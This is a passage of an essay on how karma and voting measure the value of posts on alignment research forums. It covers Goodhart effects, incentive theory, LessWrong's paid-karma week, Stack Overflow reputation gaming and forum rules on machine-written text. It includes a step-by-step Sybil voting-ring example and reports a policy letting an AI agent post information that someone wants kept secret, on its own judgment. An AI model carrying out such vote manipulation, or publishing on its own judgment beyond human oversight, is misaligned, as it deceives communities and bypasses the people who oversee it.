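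With independent errors, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, the votes carry as much information as this many independent ones:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.1, 100 votes are worth 100 / 10.9, or about 9 independent votes. A thousand votes are worth 9.9, and no number of votes is worth more than 10. A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice by looking at how people vote, yet it makes over nine-tenths of the votes redundant. (The value 0.1 is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured it on these forums.)

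A technical post that nine competent people judged separately could have a more reliable score than a popular post with 100 votes, even though the popular post will have far more karma.

### What a high score predicts

For normally distributed quantities, a short calculation gives the size of the shortfall that regressional Goodhart causes.

Take the earlier model, M = G + X, where M is a post's karma, G its value and X an error that is independent of its value. Measure each quantity as a distance from its average. If G has variance g² and X has variance x², the best estimate of value from karma is

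expected G = [g² / (g² + x²)] × M

The fraction in brackets is the share of karma's variance that comes from real differences in value. It equals r², where r is the correlation between karma and value. Karma's standard deviation is also 1/r times that of value. If each is measured in its own standard deviations, one factor of r cancels and leaves

expected value = r × score

The actual values of posts with that score are spread around this with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Here are the results for Young's 0.47, where √(1 − r²) is about 0.88:

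| Karma, in standard deviations above average | Expected value | Chance that value is at least as far above average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 11% |
| 3 | 1.41 | 3.6% |

A post three standard deviations above average in karma is therefore probably good, but it has only about a 3.6% chance of being at least that far above average in value. A post picked at random has about a 0.13% chance, over 25 times lower, so someone with no other information still has good reason to read the high-karma post.

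The same formula gives the loss from selecting on karma. If a forum could identify the truly best 5% of its posts, their average value would be about 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. The top 5% by karma would average 0.97. The forum gets a bit less than half of what perfect selection would give it, even though nobody has gamed anything. (Authors who deliberately write for karma could make this worse.)

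These figures are only illustrative. Young's 0.47 is a rough correlation between ranks that uses a made-up rank for over half the posts, and neither karma nor research value is likely to follow a normal distribution.

Young also estimated the loss in money by guessing how often better-ranked posts would lead funders to spend differently. The model gave a median gain of about $9 million, with a 90% range from a loss of $9 million to a gain of $250 million. A commenter found that the software had misread one of the input ranges, and that a corrected version gave about an even chance of almost no gain. Most of the inputs were guesses, so the model shows little more than that redirecting a few grants could justify the cost of a developer's time.

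### When harder selection stops helping

When value and error are both normally distributed, a higher score always predicts a higher value, though the expected gain in value is smaller than the gain in score. The alignment researchers Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas showed in 2023 that this can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. As the score cut-off rises, the average value of the posts above it can fall back to the average of all posts.

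Suppose a post's score is its value plus ordinary error, which are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One post in a thousand also gets 10 extra points for reasons unrelated to its value, perhaps because a celebrity linked to it. A post scoring 4 almost certainly had no such help, and its expected value is 2. Reaching 10 without help would take an extremely unlikely combination of quality and luck, so a post with that score almost certainly got the extra points, and its expected value is 0, the same as a random post's.

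In this example, very high scores become informative again because the bonus is always 10 points. In Kwa and Thomas's case, boosts of every size occur and large ones don't become rare quickly enough, so a post is more likely to have cleared the cut-off through an enormous boost than through enormous value, no matter how high the cut-off is. This happens even if nobody games the score, and the relationship M = G + X holds throughout.

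The result requires value and error to be independent. The error must also be heavy-tailed, with a tail sufficiently heavier than that of value. If both have thin tails, as when they are normally distributed, harder selection still yields better posts.

Herding could give karma heavy-tailed errors, because each increase in a post's score brings in readers who may increase it further. But research value may be heavy-tailed too. Young suggested that some posts are 1,000 times as valuable as others, and if that's right, the highest scores could still mostly belong to exceptionally valuable posts. The errors also partly depend on value, since a good post is more likely to set off herding. One LessWrong user thought that karma and review votes rose together up to about 150 karma but were unrelated above that, as the theory would predict for heavy-tailed errors. However, few posts score that high,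 so the pattern could be noise.

The theorem also describes what happens as the cut-off rises without limit, but a forum chooses from perhaps a few hundred posts a month and may never select hard enough for the problem to appear. Using karma to pick the best ten posts of the month is therefore much safer than assuming that the highest-scoring post of the decade is the best.

### Correcting for the error

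A forum that knows roughly how noisy its scores are can shrink them towards the average. With r at 0.47, r² is about 0.22, so only 22% of the distance from the average should count. If posts average 30 karma and one has 150, the estimate is

30 + 0.22 × (150 − 30) ≈ 56

This adjustment helps a grantmaker judge how impressed to be by 150 karma, but it doesn't change the ranking because it shrinks every post's estimated value by the same proportion.

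Shrinking scores toward the average changes the ranking when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose readers give star ratings, the average post gets 3 stars, and the forum adds 10 artificial 3-star ratings to every post. A post with five ratings averaging 4.8 then scores 3.6, while a post with 80 ratings averaging 4.4 scores about 4.2. Raelifin's proposal for LessWrong uses artificial ratings in much the same way. If voters copy each other, however, the formula should use the number of effectively independent ratings, or it will shrink the scores of popular posts too little.

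A forum could also shrink each post's karma towards the average for its topic, and judge the post by how far it stands above that average. This would help a technical post that did very well among technical posts. But if one topic is more valuable than another, treating their averages as equal loses that difference, and someone has to decide which differences between topics are real.

Adding a new source of information usually helps more than rescaling an old one. If karma has a correlation of 0.47 with value, and a second measure is equally good but makes independent errors, their average has a correlation of about 0.60 with value. A post three standard deviations above the mean on the combined score then has an expected value 1.80 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.41 for karma alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined score's correlation with value is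 only 0.52. A panel of experts who can see a post's karma while rating it may therefore add less information than a smaller panel who can't.

Hiding scores until people have voted would make ordinary votes more independent too. In the conversation that led to Gwern's experiment, one person suggested hiding karma as Hacker News does. But readers would lose a guide to what is worth their time, and the order of the front page would still show roughly which posts were popular. A forum could reduce that second problem by briefly showing some new posts in random positions.

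The right way to combine two measures of a post's value depends on which mistakes matter most. The EA Forum's featured page accepts a post if either a moderator or enough voters like it. This lets in good posts that one of them missed, but also bad posts that either one wrongly liked. Averaging their ratings is stricter, because a post that one rates poorly needs a very strong rating from the other. For unusual alignment research, the worst outcome may be that nobody reads a good idea, so accepting posts that either one likes seems better.

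A forum could check how much any of this would help by asking a few alignment researchers to rate a random sample of posts without seeing their authors or karma. If 100 posts gave a correlation of 0.47 between ratings and karma, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.30 to 0.61. That interval is still wide, but the sample would include the low-karma posts that Young's comparison left out.

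## How authors change their work when the score pays

The correlations between karma and value come from posts whose authors mostly stood to gain readers and some standing. If a forum makes the score worth more, authors have a reason to write different posts, and the old correlations may not hold for those posts. Economists have studied the same problem with employees and bonuses.

### Paying for one task out of several

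Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the standard theory in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. A bonus for a measured task gets more of it done. But the other tasks lose effort, even though they pay as much as before, because the worker could spend that time earning the bonus. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid by test scores have a reason to drill test questions and spend less time encouraging curiosity.

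The size of the shift depends on how readily the worker will swap one task for another. Suppose a worker finds two tasks equally tiring per hour and will happily do some work without a bonus. The worker is willing to divide the time however the employer asks, but will do only one task if it earns even a tiny bonus and the other doesn't. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer who needs both tasks may then do best to pay a flat wage, even if one of them is easy to measure.

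Some alignment researchers who write for forums are probably close to this case, because they enjoy the work and would do it anyway. They may enjoy checking a proof as much as writing about the week's AI news, but the news post will probably earn more karma.

### The angle between score and value

George Baker, in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), gave a way to calculate how much a bad measure costs. Suppose an author can put effort into depth, which means getting the research right, or into appeal, which means picking a popular topic and making the post easy to read. Each unit of depth adds 3 to the post's value and 1 to its score. Each unit of appeal adds 1 to its value and 3 to its score. Baker treats these pairs of weights, (3, 1) for value and (1, 3) for the score, as two arrows, and measures distortion by the angle between them. The cosine of that angle is

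(3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√(3² + 1²) × √(1² + 3²)) = 6 / 10 = 0.6

If the cosine were 1, the author would raise the score and the value with the same mix of effort. At 0, chasing the score would add no value, and below 0 it would reduce value.

Now suppose the cost of effort is half the sum of the squares of depth and appeal, so that each further unit is harder than the last. An author who earns *b* dollars per point will put in *b* units of depth and 3*b* units of appeal. Leaving luck aside, and counting value in dollars, the results are:

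| What earns the payment | Depth | Appeal | Value | Cost of effort | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value itself, at $1 per unit | 3 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Score, at $1 per point | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Score, at $0.60 per point | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Score, at $1.20 per point | 1.2 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |

At $1 per point, paying for the score produces 60% of the value that paying for a perfect measure would. The author works just as hard in both cases, so the net gain after subtracting the cost of effort is only a fifth of what a perfect measure would give. The best rate is $0.60 per point, which raises the net gain to 36% of that amount, and above $1.20 the payment does more harm than good. A forum that knows its score is distorted should therefore attach a weaker reward to it.

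Young's correlation of 0.47 describes posts that people have already written, while this cosine describes how value changes when authors try to raise their scores. If good researchers also tend to write good titles, karma and value will be correlated across posts, but an author who responds to a payment by writing a catchier title will raise only the karma. So even a high correlation wouldn't show that paying for karma is safe.

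Baker's model also assumes that authors do nothing without a payment, which makes the payment look better than it would on a forum where people already write for free and have limited time. Suppose an author has 10 hours a week, and each hour adds to value and score at the same rates as before. With no payment, the author spends 8 hours on depth and 2 on appeal, which gives a value of 26 and a score of 14. A payment for the score persuades the author to reverse the split. The score then nearly doubles to 26, while the value falls by nearly half to 14.

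The author might also work longer because of the payment. With the new split, each hour produces 1.4 units of value, so the author would need to work about 18.6 hours to get back to 26 units. Whether paying for karma helps therefore depends largely on how much of the effort it attracts is new and how much is diverted from better work.

### Good Heart Week

LessWrong tried paying for karma in April 2022, half as a joke. On 1 April, *Replacing Karma with Good Heart Tokens (Worth $1!)* announced that the site would replace karma with tokens and pay $1 for each one. The tokens' name is a pun on Goodhart's law. The announcement claimed that karma was highly correlated with value, and asked people to try hard not to let bad incentives sway them, such as wanting to give money to their friends.

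Votes counted only when existing accounts cast them on new posts and comments, and authors earned nothing from their own votes. The launch rules capped each user at 600 tokens, and nobody could cash out fewer than 25. A leaderboard appeared at the top of the site, with the leaders' names in colour. Users could keep the money or direct it to a charity.

People tested the rules almost immediately. The moderators caught two users and an account named as an "evil sock puppet" running a voting ring. They confiscated all three accounts' tokens and fined each account 1,000, about five times what the highest earner had made by then. One of the two users appealed in the style of a defence lawyer, saying that his client had since written two honest articles and could never work off such a debt. A moderator relented and reset each user's balance to what they had earned from posts minus 50, which left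 them with −22 and 114. All of this was in fun, and people who trade votes in earnest are unlikely to give their accounts such obvious names.

In *Good Heart Donation Lottery*, Gordon Seidoh Worley, a longtime user, asked readers to strong-upvote his post and promised to give the proceeds to a charity chosen by lottery. Readers also voted on answers that each named a charity, and a charity's chance of winning was proportional to the tokens its answer earned. If two charities had 420 and 69 tokens, the first would have about an 86% chance of winning.

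Worley promised to make up the difference if the votes raised less than $600. He also offered the winning charity another $1,000 if he finished first on the leaderboard, and threatened to donate $1,000 to a charity a rival disliked if that rival outbid him for votes and won. Someone could now upvote his post to fund malaria nets, whatever they thought of the post.

That night Ben Pace of the LessWrong team announced that the payments were real and would continue until the end of Thursday 7 April. The team banned voting rings and fundraising, and said it would check the votes for suspicious patterns at the end of the week. It also made votes on posts worth four times as many tokens as votes on comments, then reduced this to three times on the afternoon of 2 April. The cap on what a user could redeem rose to 1,000 tokens. Worley withdrew his bid for first place and told readers not to vote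 just to inflate the pot, but raised his guarantee to $1,000.

Pace did not think LessWrong should pay for karma permanently. He expected that paying for months or years would attract people with different motives, who would then vote and change the site's culture for the worse. He also expected that he would have to spend much of his life catching cheats. But he thought a week of payments was too short for this to happen, and that a stronger reward might get regular users to write things they had been putting off.

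This argument fits the theory fairly well. In a week, the voters are mostly people who joined for other reasons and still hold their old standards. Over a year, the payment would change both the posts and the people judging them, so the score could become a worse measure while the reward for raising it stayed the same.

### How to earn tokens

Worley was fourth on the leaderboard when he described his methods in *How I Got So Much GHT*. He had committed to donating $1,000 and wanted to earn back as much as he could without neglecting his job. So he decided to write posts that he wouldn't normally think worth the effort, even if they were less likely to be new or to last.

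Most of these posts were about software engineering, his job. He spent one to two hours on each and chose subjects he knew well enough to write about from experience. He avoided controversy, and he also avoided specialist subjects, including AI safety, since people probably don't upvote what they don't understand. He posted every day, linked back to his earlier posts, and sometimes published a second post if the day's first one did badly.

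Worley did not consider this an abuse of the system, because he was giving people what they wanted to read. He may be right that readers benefited, but an alignment forum that rewarded authors this way would have encouraged a willing author to stop writing about alignment.

Worley's posts usually received 10 to 20 upvotes. If each upvote was worth one point, a post earned $30 to $60 at the final rate, or $15 to $60 per hour of writing. He thought he would have dropped off the leaderboard after the first day if enough of the site's best-known authors had competed in the same way. Most of them apparently had better uses for their time, so the money may have most affected people who found $15 to $60 an hour, or a place on the leaderboard, attractive.

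During the experiment, Thomas Kwa, one of the researchers behind the result on heavy-tailed errors, wrote a satirical guide called *5 Tips for Good Hearting*. It advised authors to split a good idea into several posts and comments, because a reader can give each one a separate strong upvote. Kwa explained his own tips in separate comments. He also recommended posts about current events and lists with titles like his. A post earns most of its tokens in the two to four days it spends on the front page, so an author gets little for writing something that people will still remember years later. Kwa wrote that posts people appreciate only in hindsight are the worst of all.

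Kwa supported the advice to write low-effort posts with a calculation of tokens earned per hour. Few posts earn more than about 300 tokens. A 300-token post that takes 20 hours earns 15 tokens an hour, so a one-hour post needs only 15 tokens to match that rate. The median post earned about 20 to 25. Twenty one-hour posts at the median would therefore earn 400 to 500 tokens in the time it takes to write one excellent post for 300.

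Giving posts three times as many tokens per point as comments doesn't change this comparison, because it triples both totals. The 1,000-token cap makes the problem worse. At three tokens per point, one excellent post would earn about 900 tokens, so its author could gain only about 100 more by writing a second.

One user thought a 200-karma post was more than twice as hard to write as a 100-karma post, and more than twice as valuable. If so, paying the same amount for every point undervalues the best posts. Another user suggested raising a post's karma to the power 1.5. A post with 300 karma would then earn about 5,200 units, more than the 2,500 that twenty posts with 25 karma would earn together. But each extra vote would be worth more on an already popular post, which would increase the reward for hype and vote trading.

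Readers punished some of the most obvious attempts to earn tokens. Kwa's balance fell to −17 before another user raised it with strong upvotes. One user noticed that people tolerated posts begging for votes at first but soon began to strong-downvote them. Downvoting probably works better against begging than against Worley's approach, because his posts gave readers no obvious reason to object.

### Drafts that people finally finished

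The experiment also got people to do work they had been putting off. One user reached the site's limit of five posts on the first day by publishing old drafts, then took down the least popular to make room for a better one. Another wrote a new post, published a draft from the previous year, and then wrote up an idea they'd had for months. A third wrote a post they otherwise wouldn't have and expected to write one or two more by the end of the week.

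A short-lived reward is a good way to get old drafts finished. Their authors have already done much of the thinking, so they can't easily redirect that effort towards whatever is popular this week. A deadline may be all they need. This could be especially useful for alignment research, where rough ideas can't help other people until they're shared.

The length of the experiment mattered too. One author had considered publishing several unfinished drafts on 1 April, but the extension gave the author a reason to spend a few days improving the drafts.

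Some readers thought the site had more excellent writing than they could keep up with, while another complained that the money had encouraged a lot of bad posts. Both could be right, since a reward for finishing drafts will bring out good drafts as well as ones the author was right to abandon.

### People whom the money put off

Some users wrote less because of the payments. One didn't want to look greedy, and feared that voters watching for cheating would treat them harshly. Another had assumed the money was a joke but still felt reluctant to post or comment. A third felt that downvoting an unclear comment now meant taking money from its author, which could have discouraged people from criticising bad posts.

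A pseudonymous user raised more serious objections. They disliked the idea of moderators inspecting votes to protect the payments, and pointed out that the scheme disadvantaged anonymous users, because money is hard to transfer anonymously. They also argued that established users would avoid risky comments, and that people would start voting on whether someone deserved money instead of whether a comment deserved attention. The user left for the rest of the week, and decided to keep their account but stop posting controversial opinions.

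Pace replied that the team had always made occasional checks for vote manipulation and tried to protect people's identities. But he admitted he had thought mainly about how most users would react, and had wrongly predicted that those who disliked the scheme would find it a minor annoyance.

Experiments outside research forums have found that payment can reduce effort. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli high-school students who collected for charity door to door. All the students heard a speech about the importance of the work, and some were also promised 1% or 10% of what they raised, paid from a separate fund. The unpaid students raised the most, about 239 shekels on average, compared with about 154 for those promised 1% and about 219 for those promised 10%.

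An online community that pays for contributions may lose its most committed members even as its totals improve. *Motivation of User-Generated Content* (Yacheng Sun, Xiaojing Dong and Shelby McIntyre, 2017) examined a review site that started paying for reviews. Total contributions rose, but the payment appeared to increase contributions from members with few friends on the site and reduce them from members with many. If LessWrong members reacted similarly, the total number of posts would not show it.

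### Why one week settles so little

Pace's team did not randomly choose which authors to pay, so anyone comparing the week with an ordinary one would have to separate the effect of the money from that of other changes, including the leaderboard and deadline introduced at the same time. One user thought the leaderboard was the strongest incentive of the three. Others ignored the experiment because they thought it was an April Fool's joke.

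There was also a lot of AI news. OpenAI announced its image generator DALL·E 2 on 6 April. A short post from the next day about playing with it has 166 karma, while a 32-minute essay on truthfulness posted that same day has 12. This fits Kwa's advice about current events, but people would probably have wanted to read about DALL·E 2 even if nobody had been paying for votes.

The number of posts is hard to interpret for the same reasons. Authors published about 50 posts in 41 hours near the end of the week, or roughly 29 a day. Even if the normal rate was much lower, some of them may have published in April what they would otherwise have published in May. One user suggested comparing the two weeks after the experiment with the trend before it. That would help show whether people had just published earlier, though it wouldn't remove the effect of the news.

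Counting karma wouldn't show whether the posts were better, because people were trying to earn karma. A more informative experiment would randomly offer payment to half of a group of willing authors and ask researchers to rate everything the group wrote, without telling them who had received the offer. It would also need to record work that authors postponed. If a researcher sets aside a month-long project to write four popular posts, ratings of those posts won't account for the unfinished project.

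### Badges and reputation on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, offers much more data on how people respond to points and badges. It gives users reputation points when others upvote their answers, and badges for reaching fixed targets. In *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (2013), Ashton Anderson, Daniel Huttenlocher and colleagues used the site's records to study badges for voting, including one that requires 300 votes and another that requires votes on 600 questions. They compared users' activity before and after the day each one earned a badge. Users voted more as they approached the target and less after reaching it.

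Part of this pattern would appear even if nobody cared about badges, so it is weaker evidence that badges change behaviour than it seems. Suppose someone casts ten votes on a random half of days and none on the rest. They will always reach their 300th vote on a ten-vote day. If we line up many such users by that day, their average activity will spike and then fall, even though none of them responded to the badge.

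Nicholas Hoernle, Gregory Kehne and colleagues called this pattern "phantom steering" in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (2020). Using data from thousands of Stack Overflow users and a model that allowed for this effect, they estimated that only about 20% responded to the badges. Most of the others still contributed a lot. A forum could still change noticeably if a fifth of its users wrote for the score, especially if those users also posted the most often.

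Reputation points may matter more to users because employers can see them. Lei Xu, Tingting Nian and Luís Cabral tested this in *What Makes Geeks Tick?* (2020) by following Stack Overflow users before and after they found a new job. People who have just started a job are busier, so a drop in activity alone wouldn't show that they had been trying to impress employers. The researchers compared activities that raise reputation, such as answering questions, with activities that don't, such as editing. After people found jobs, reputation-raising activity fell by 23.7% and the other activity fell by 7.4%.

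The gap of about 16 percentage points suggests that a substantial share of the answers came from people who wanted a better job. The comparison is imperfect because a new job could reduce someone's interest in answering questions more than their interest in editing. The study measured how much people contributed, not whether career concerns changed the quality of their answers. On Stack Overflow, the asker can often run the suggested code to see whether it works, so a programmer who wants reputation has good reason to answer correctly. An alignment researcher looking for a job may want karma just as much, but readers can't check most of that researcher's writing as quickly.

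## Vote rings, false accounts and machine-written posts

Some people gain karma by arranging votes instead of persuading readers. Friends can form a voting ring and agree to upvote one another, or one person can open many accounts and vote from all of them, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The same methods can push an opponent's score down.

### How people rig votes

LessWrong has dealt with vote rings, false accounts and machine-written posts. In 2014 it banned a user for mass-downvoting other people, and he came back under new names. When the site paid users for karma in 2022, a small vote ring formed almost immediately. The moderators say they routinely monitor voting data with the names removed, and very rarely look up who cast particular votes because a pattern seems suspicious.

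For *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021), Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues searched the programmers' site's discussion boards for "voting ring" and read a random 1,697 of the 8,551 posts they found. Only 74 described a way to cheat. Voting rings came up most often, but this is weak evidence of how common they are, since the researchers had searched for them by name.

The other schemes exploited the site's other rewards or targeted other users. Someone who asks a question can offer some of their own reputation as a bounty for a good answer, then award it to a friend. One badge goes to people who write a popular answer to a very unpopular question, so a group can vote a question down to a score of −5 and then vote a friend's answer up to 20. Some users made pointless edits to earn 2 points per edit. Others downvoted people in revenge, or were suspected of working together to close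 their targets' posts. One victim counted four rounds of revenge votes, two of them small enough to attract little attention.

The researchers also wrote programs to find cheats. The first linked pairs of users who had answered each other's questions, about 21,000 people in all, and looked for groups with many more links among themselves than expected by chance. If two users have k₁ and k₂ links in a network of m links, the expected number of links between them is about k₁k₂/2m. For two accounts that have answered each other 13 times and have no other links, in a network of 50,000 links, that is 13 × 13 / 100,000, or about 0.002. The program flagged isolated groups like this if they also met another criterion, such as always answering one another within 24 hours. A second program looked for users whose reputation had jumped from one quarter to the next.

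Stack Overflow had taken reputation away from about 60 to 80% of the users these programs flagged. That suggests the programs are good at finding cheats, but it can't show how many they miss. In the suspicious groups, Stack Overflow had often penalized only one or two members. Many of the flagged users were still active after losing reputation several times.

An alignment forum would have more trouble with this method. If a dozen people work on a narrow problem, they may mostly read and upvote one another because few others can follow the work, so their votes would look much like a vote ring's. A moderator could tell the two groups apart by reading the posts, but might need to be a specialist.

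### Why forums make newcomers pay

Banning a cheat does little good if they can open another account a minute later. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows how this affects honest newcomers.

The model is a game with many players, paired at random in each round. Each player can cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and new ones replace them. Everyone can look up the moves made under any name, but players can take a new name for free, and nobody can then tell them from real newcomers.

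If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had cheated in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 point, getting 2 instead of 1. In the next round, they must cooperate while their partner defects, so they lose 2 points, getting −1 instead of 1. They have a 1 − α chance of still being in the game, so their expected loss is 2(1 − α), which is at least as large as the gain if no more than half of the players leave each round.

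When new names are free, a cheat can avoid punishment by taking one. Players can prevent this by treating every newcomer for one round as badly as they would a known cheat, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying dues". A cheat then gains nothing by starting again. But honest newcomers are treated badly too, and when a veteran defects against a newcomer who cooperates, the pair gets 1 point in total instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated.

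Players could avoid these dues by threatening to stop cooperating forever if anyone defects. In theory, the threat would deter everyone from defecting, but a single malicious player, or someone who pressed the wrong key, would end cooperation for everybody. Friedman and Resnick proved that when a small share of players are malicious or make mistakes, no equilibrium achieves much more cooperation than one with dues for newcomers.

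The proof depends on new names being free. An entry fee would let a forum trust newcomers immediately, but it would keep out people who expect to gain little from joining. Friedman and Resnick also proposed giving each person one pseudonym per community that they can never replace, so a banned user couldn't return under a new one. Cryptography would keep the pseudonym separate from the person's real name, so a whistleblower could stay anonymous. Someone would still have to check that nobody received two pseudonyms.

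The model also uses reputation only to motivate good behaviour, and leaves out differences in skill. Skill matters a great deal on a research forum, and readers can judge a newcomer's skill from their first post. One good post may be enough to make readers trust someone they know nothing else about, but only while good posts are hard to fake.

### Why false accounts beat equal treatment

In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that a large class of scoring rules, which they called symmetric, can't resist Sybil attacks. They considered a network of accounts in which each link records how much one account trusts another. A scoring rule is symmetric if an account's score depends only on the pattern of links, so that swapping the names on two accounts would swap their scores.

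Suppose Ann has the highest score on a forum and Bob has a low one. Bob creates a false copy of every account and makes the copies rate one another exactly as the real accounts do. The false Ann now has the same pattern of links as the real one, so a symmetric rule has to give them the same score, and an account that Bob controls ties for first place. The only symmetric rules that avoid this are those that rank everyone equally.

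Bob wouldn't usually need to copy the whole forum. Suppose he opens eleven new accounts on LessWrong, and in each round every account posts a comment and gets strong upvotes from the other ten. After the first round, each account has 10 karma, which makes its strong vote worth 2 points, so the next round gives each account 20 more. By round 27, all eleven accounts have 1,000 karma and strong votes worth 6 points, so Bob can move any post's score by 66 points. The moderators would probably notice, because he'd have to post 297 comments, each upvoted by his other ten accounts.

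The theorem doesn't apply to rules that treat some accounts differently from the start. If trust has to come from a list of accounts the forum already trusts, Bob's copies get none, because no account on the list trusts them. EigenTrust, an algorithm designed for file-sharing networks, can use such a list. But whoever chooses the list decides whose judgement counts, and may pass on their own blind spots. The theorem also assumes that a person can create any number of accounts and that the rule uses only the links between them. A forum can remove the first assumption by limiting each person to one account, or the second by having people read what the accounts post.

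### When plausible posts became cheap

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write 297 passable comments in minutes, a task that used to take weeks. It can also write a long technical post with equations and a discussion of earlier work. Such a post used to show that its author had put in at least some effort, but now it may take much longer to read than to produce.

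In *Raemon's Shortform*, Raemon first estimated that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts to LessWrong about some emergent process they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. By a colleague's figures, the recent average was closer to 8 a day, up from less than one. The moderators were dealing with about 30 new users each morning, and Raemon thought they probably rejected more than three-quarters of them for submitting low-quality machine-written text.

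Chatbots may have caused some of this by recommending LessWrong. One LessWrong user spent 20 minutes asking several of them where to post such material, and every one suggested LessWrong. If chatbots are sending people there, these numbers overstate how common such posts are on forums in general.

Most of those early posts were easy to reject. Eight months later, Raemon was seeing fewer of them and more posts about months of machine-learning experiments, often by people who said they weren't experts but had tried to check the results. These newer posts used the right vocabulary but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting. The team disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate.

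Voters can't be relied on to filter out machine-written posts. One moderator saw obviously machine-written posts reach about 20 karma. In the discussion of Raemon's comments, a user posted an AI-written version of their own comment, believing it was more concise and useful. Others found it much emptier than the original. After reading it properly, the user agreed, and said it had looked good enough at first glance that they forgot to examine it as critically as their own writing.

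The EA Forum had similar problems. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader complained of finding perhaps 15 to 20 new posts a day, mostly from new users and with long, vague titles. The reader wanted to give newcomers a chance, but had learned that a long, complicated post with no upvotes from a new user was usually AI-generated. Honest newcomers who write such posts now have a harder time finding readers, much as Friedman and Resnick's model would predict.

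### What the forums now allow

LessWrong's 2025 policy barred first-time writers from using any machine-written text. It asked established users to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted writing and to avoid the typical AI assistant style. The moderators later admitted that the policy had effectively banned machine-written text, and that they had enforced it mostly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on existing ones.

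In early 2026 LessWrong began allowing machine-written text in blocks labelled with the name of the model. The rule covers text a model wrote and a person revised, and text a person wrote and a model substantially revised. It doesn't cover light editing, code, or research done with a model's help but written up in the person's own words. Software rejects posts whose unlabelled text scores too high on an AI-text detector. The site extended these automatic rejections to established users and announced that it would lower the threshold. A new user's post probably still won't be approved if it consists mostly of labelled blocks.

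The moderators' main reason is that readers want to know what the author thinks. If someone asks why an author is so confident about a claim, the author may realize that a model added it and that they don't believe it. Another moderator cared more that authors implicitly vouch for every sentence being worth reading.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected to the rule, saying that he often dictates a draft, has a model turn it into prose in his style, and edits the result. As he read the rule, he would have had to label several of his most popular posts as LLM content. He said he would probably have broken the rule or posted elsewhere. The moderators replied that those posts were fine and that the detector wouldn't have flagged them, and they offered to check other people's drafts before publication. But they didn't want authors to decide for themselves, because even high-karma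 users had too often misjudged how much a model had changed their writing.

AI agents, meaning AI systems that can carry out tasks with little supervision, can contribute to LessWrong posts if a human puts substantial work into the text and vouches for it. As an exception, an agent may post without a human collaborator if it has little-known information that it believes would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future, even if someone would prefer to keep that information secret.

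The Alignment Forum still relies on its members and moderators to vet outsiders' work, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, so LessWrong's labelling rule presumably applies to them.

The EA Forum (2026) now scans every post and labels how much AI writing it contains. The moderators previously asked authors to disclose this, but some disclosed uses that didn't matter, while others submitted low-effort machine-written posts and claimed to have edited them substantially. The moderators found Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, "remarkably accurate" at settling these cases. They also move low-quality posts off the front page, and they expect these to include nearly all fully machine-written posts.

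A LessWrong moderator warned in 2025 that detection of machine-written text might stop working within months. Both forums still rely on it, which suggests that the warning was at least premature. However, moderators can't easily measure how much machine-written text gets past a detector, because they may never identify it. A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of human-written posts would still reject about five a month on a site that receives 500 a month.

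In October 2025, the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. It was receiving too many, partly because language models had made them easy to write. The rule works without detecting machine-written text, and arXiv's volunteers no longer have to judge these papers themselves. But peer reviewers elsewhere still have to, and authors have to wait.

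*LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, which Gwern proposed in 2024, is more permissive. It would let people post AI-written text as their own if a human had improved it first, and post unimproved samples if they presented them as samples. People would be judged by what they added, but a moderator would have to decide whether they had really improved the text.

### Agents that do the research

These rules mostly concern writing, but AI agents can now do much of the research too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions from unpublished human research. The agents did all the engineering and produced results, but the original authors rejected the work in both cases. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and researchers may be harsh judges when someone else answers their question. Still, rejecting the work took people who knew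 the subject well.

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, reported that automated researchers reduced all ten of the failures they targeted, with software scoring each attempt. Together, the two studies suggest that agents do better when software can check their progress, which is also when a forum least needs expert readers.

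As writing and experiments get easier, expert judgement becomes the scarce resource. Suppose a forum gets 30 technical posts a week, 6 of them good, and an expert needs an hour to judge each one. With 30 expert hours a week, the forum can find all 6. Then AI tools add another 170 posts a week, 4 of them good. The forum now has more good research, but if its experts read 30 posts at random, they'll find only one or two of the good ones on average.

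Banning the machine-written posts would let the experts find the original 6 again but lose the other 4. That's a good trade when only about 2% of machine-written posts are good, compared with 20% of the rest. If the machine-written posts become as good as the human ones, a ban would throw out good work without making an expert's hour more productive. A ban could also discourage people from admitting that they had used AI.

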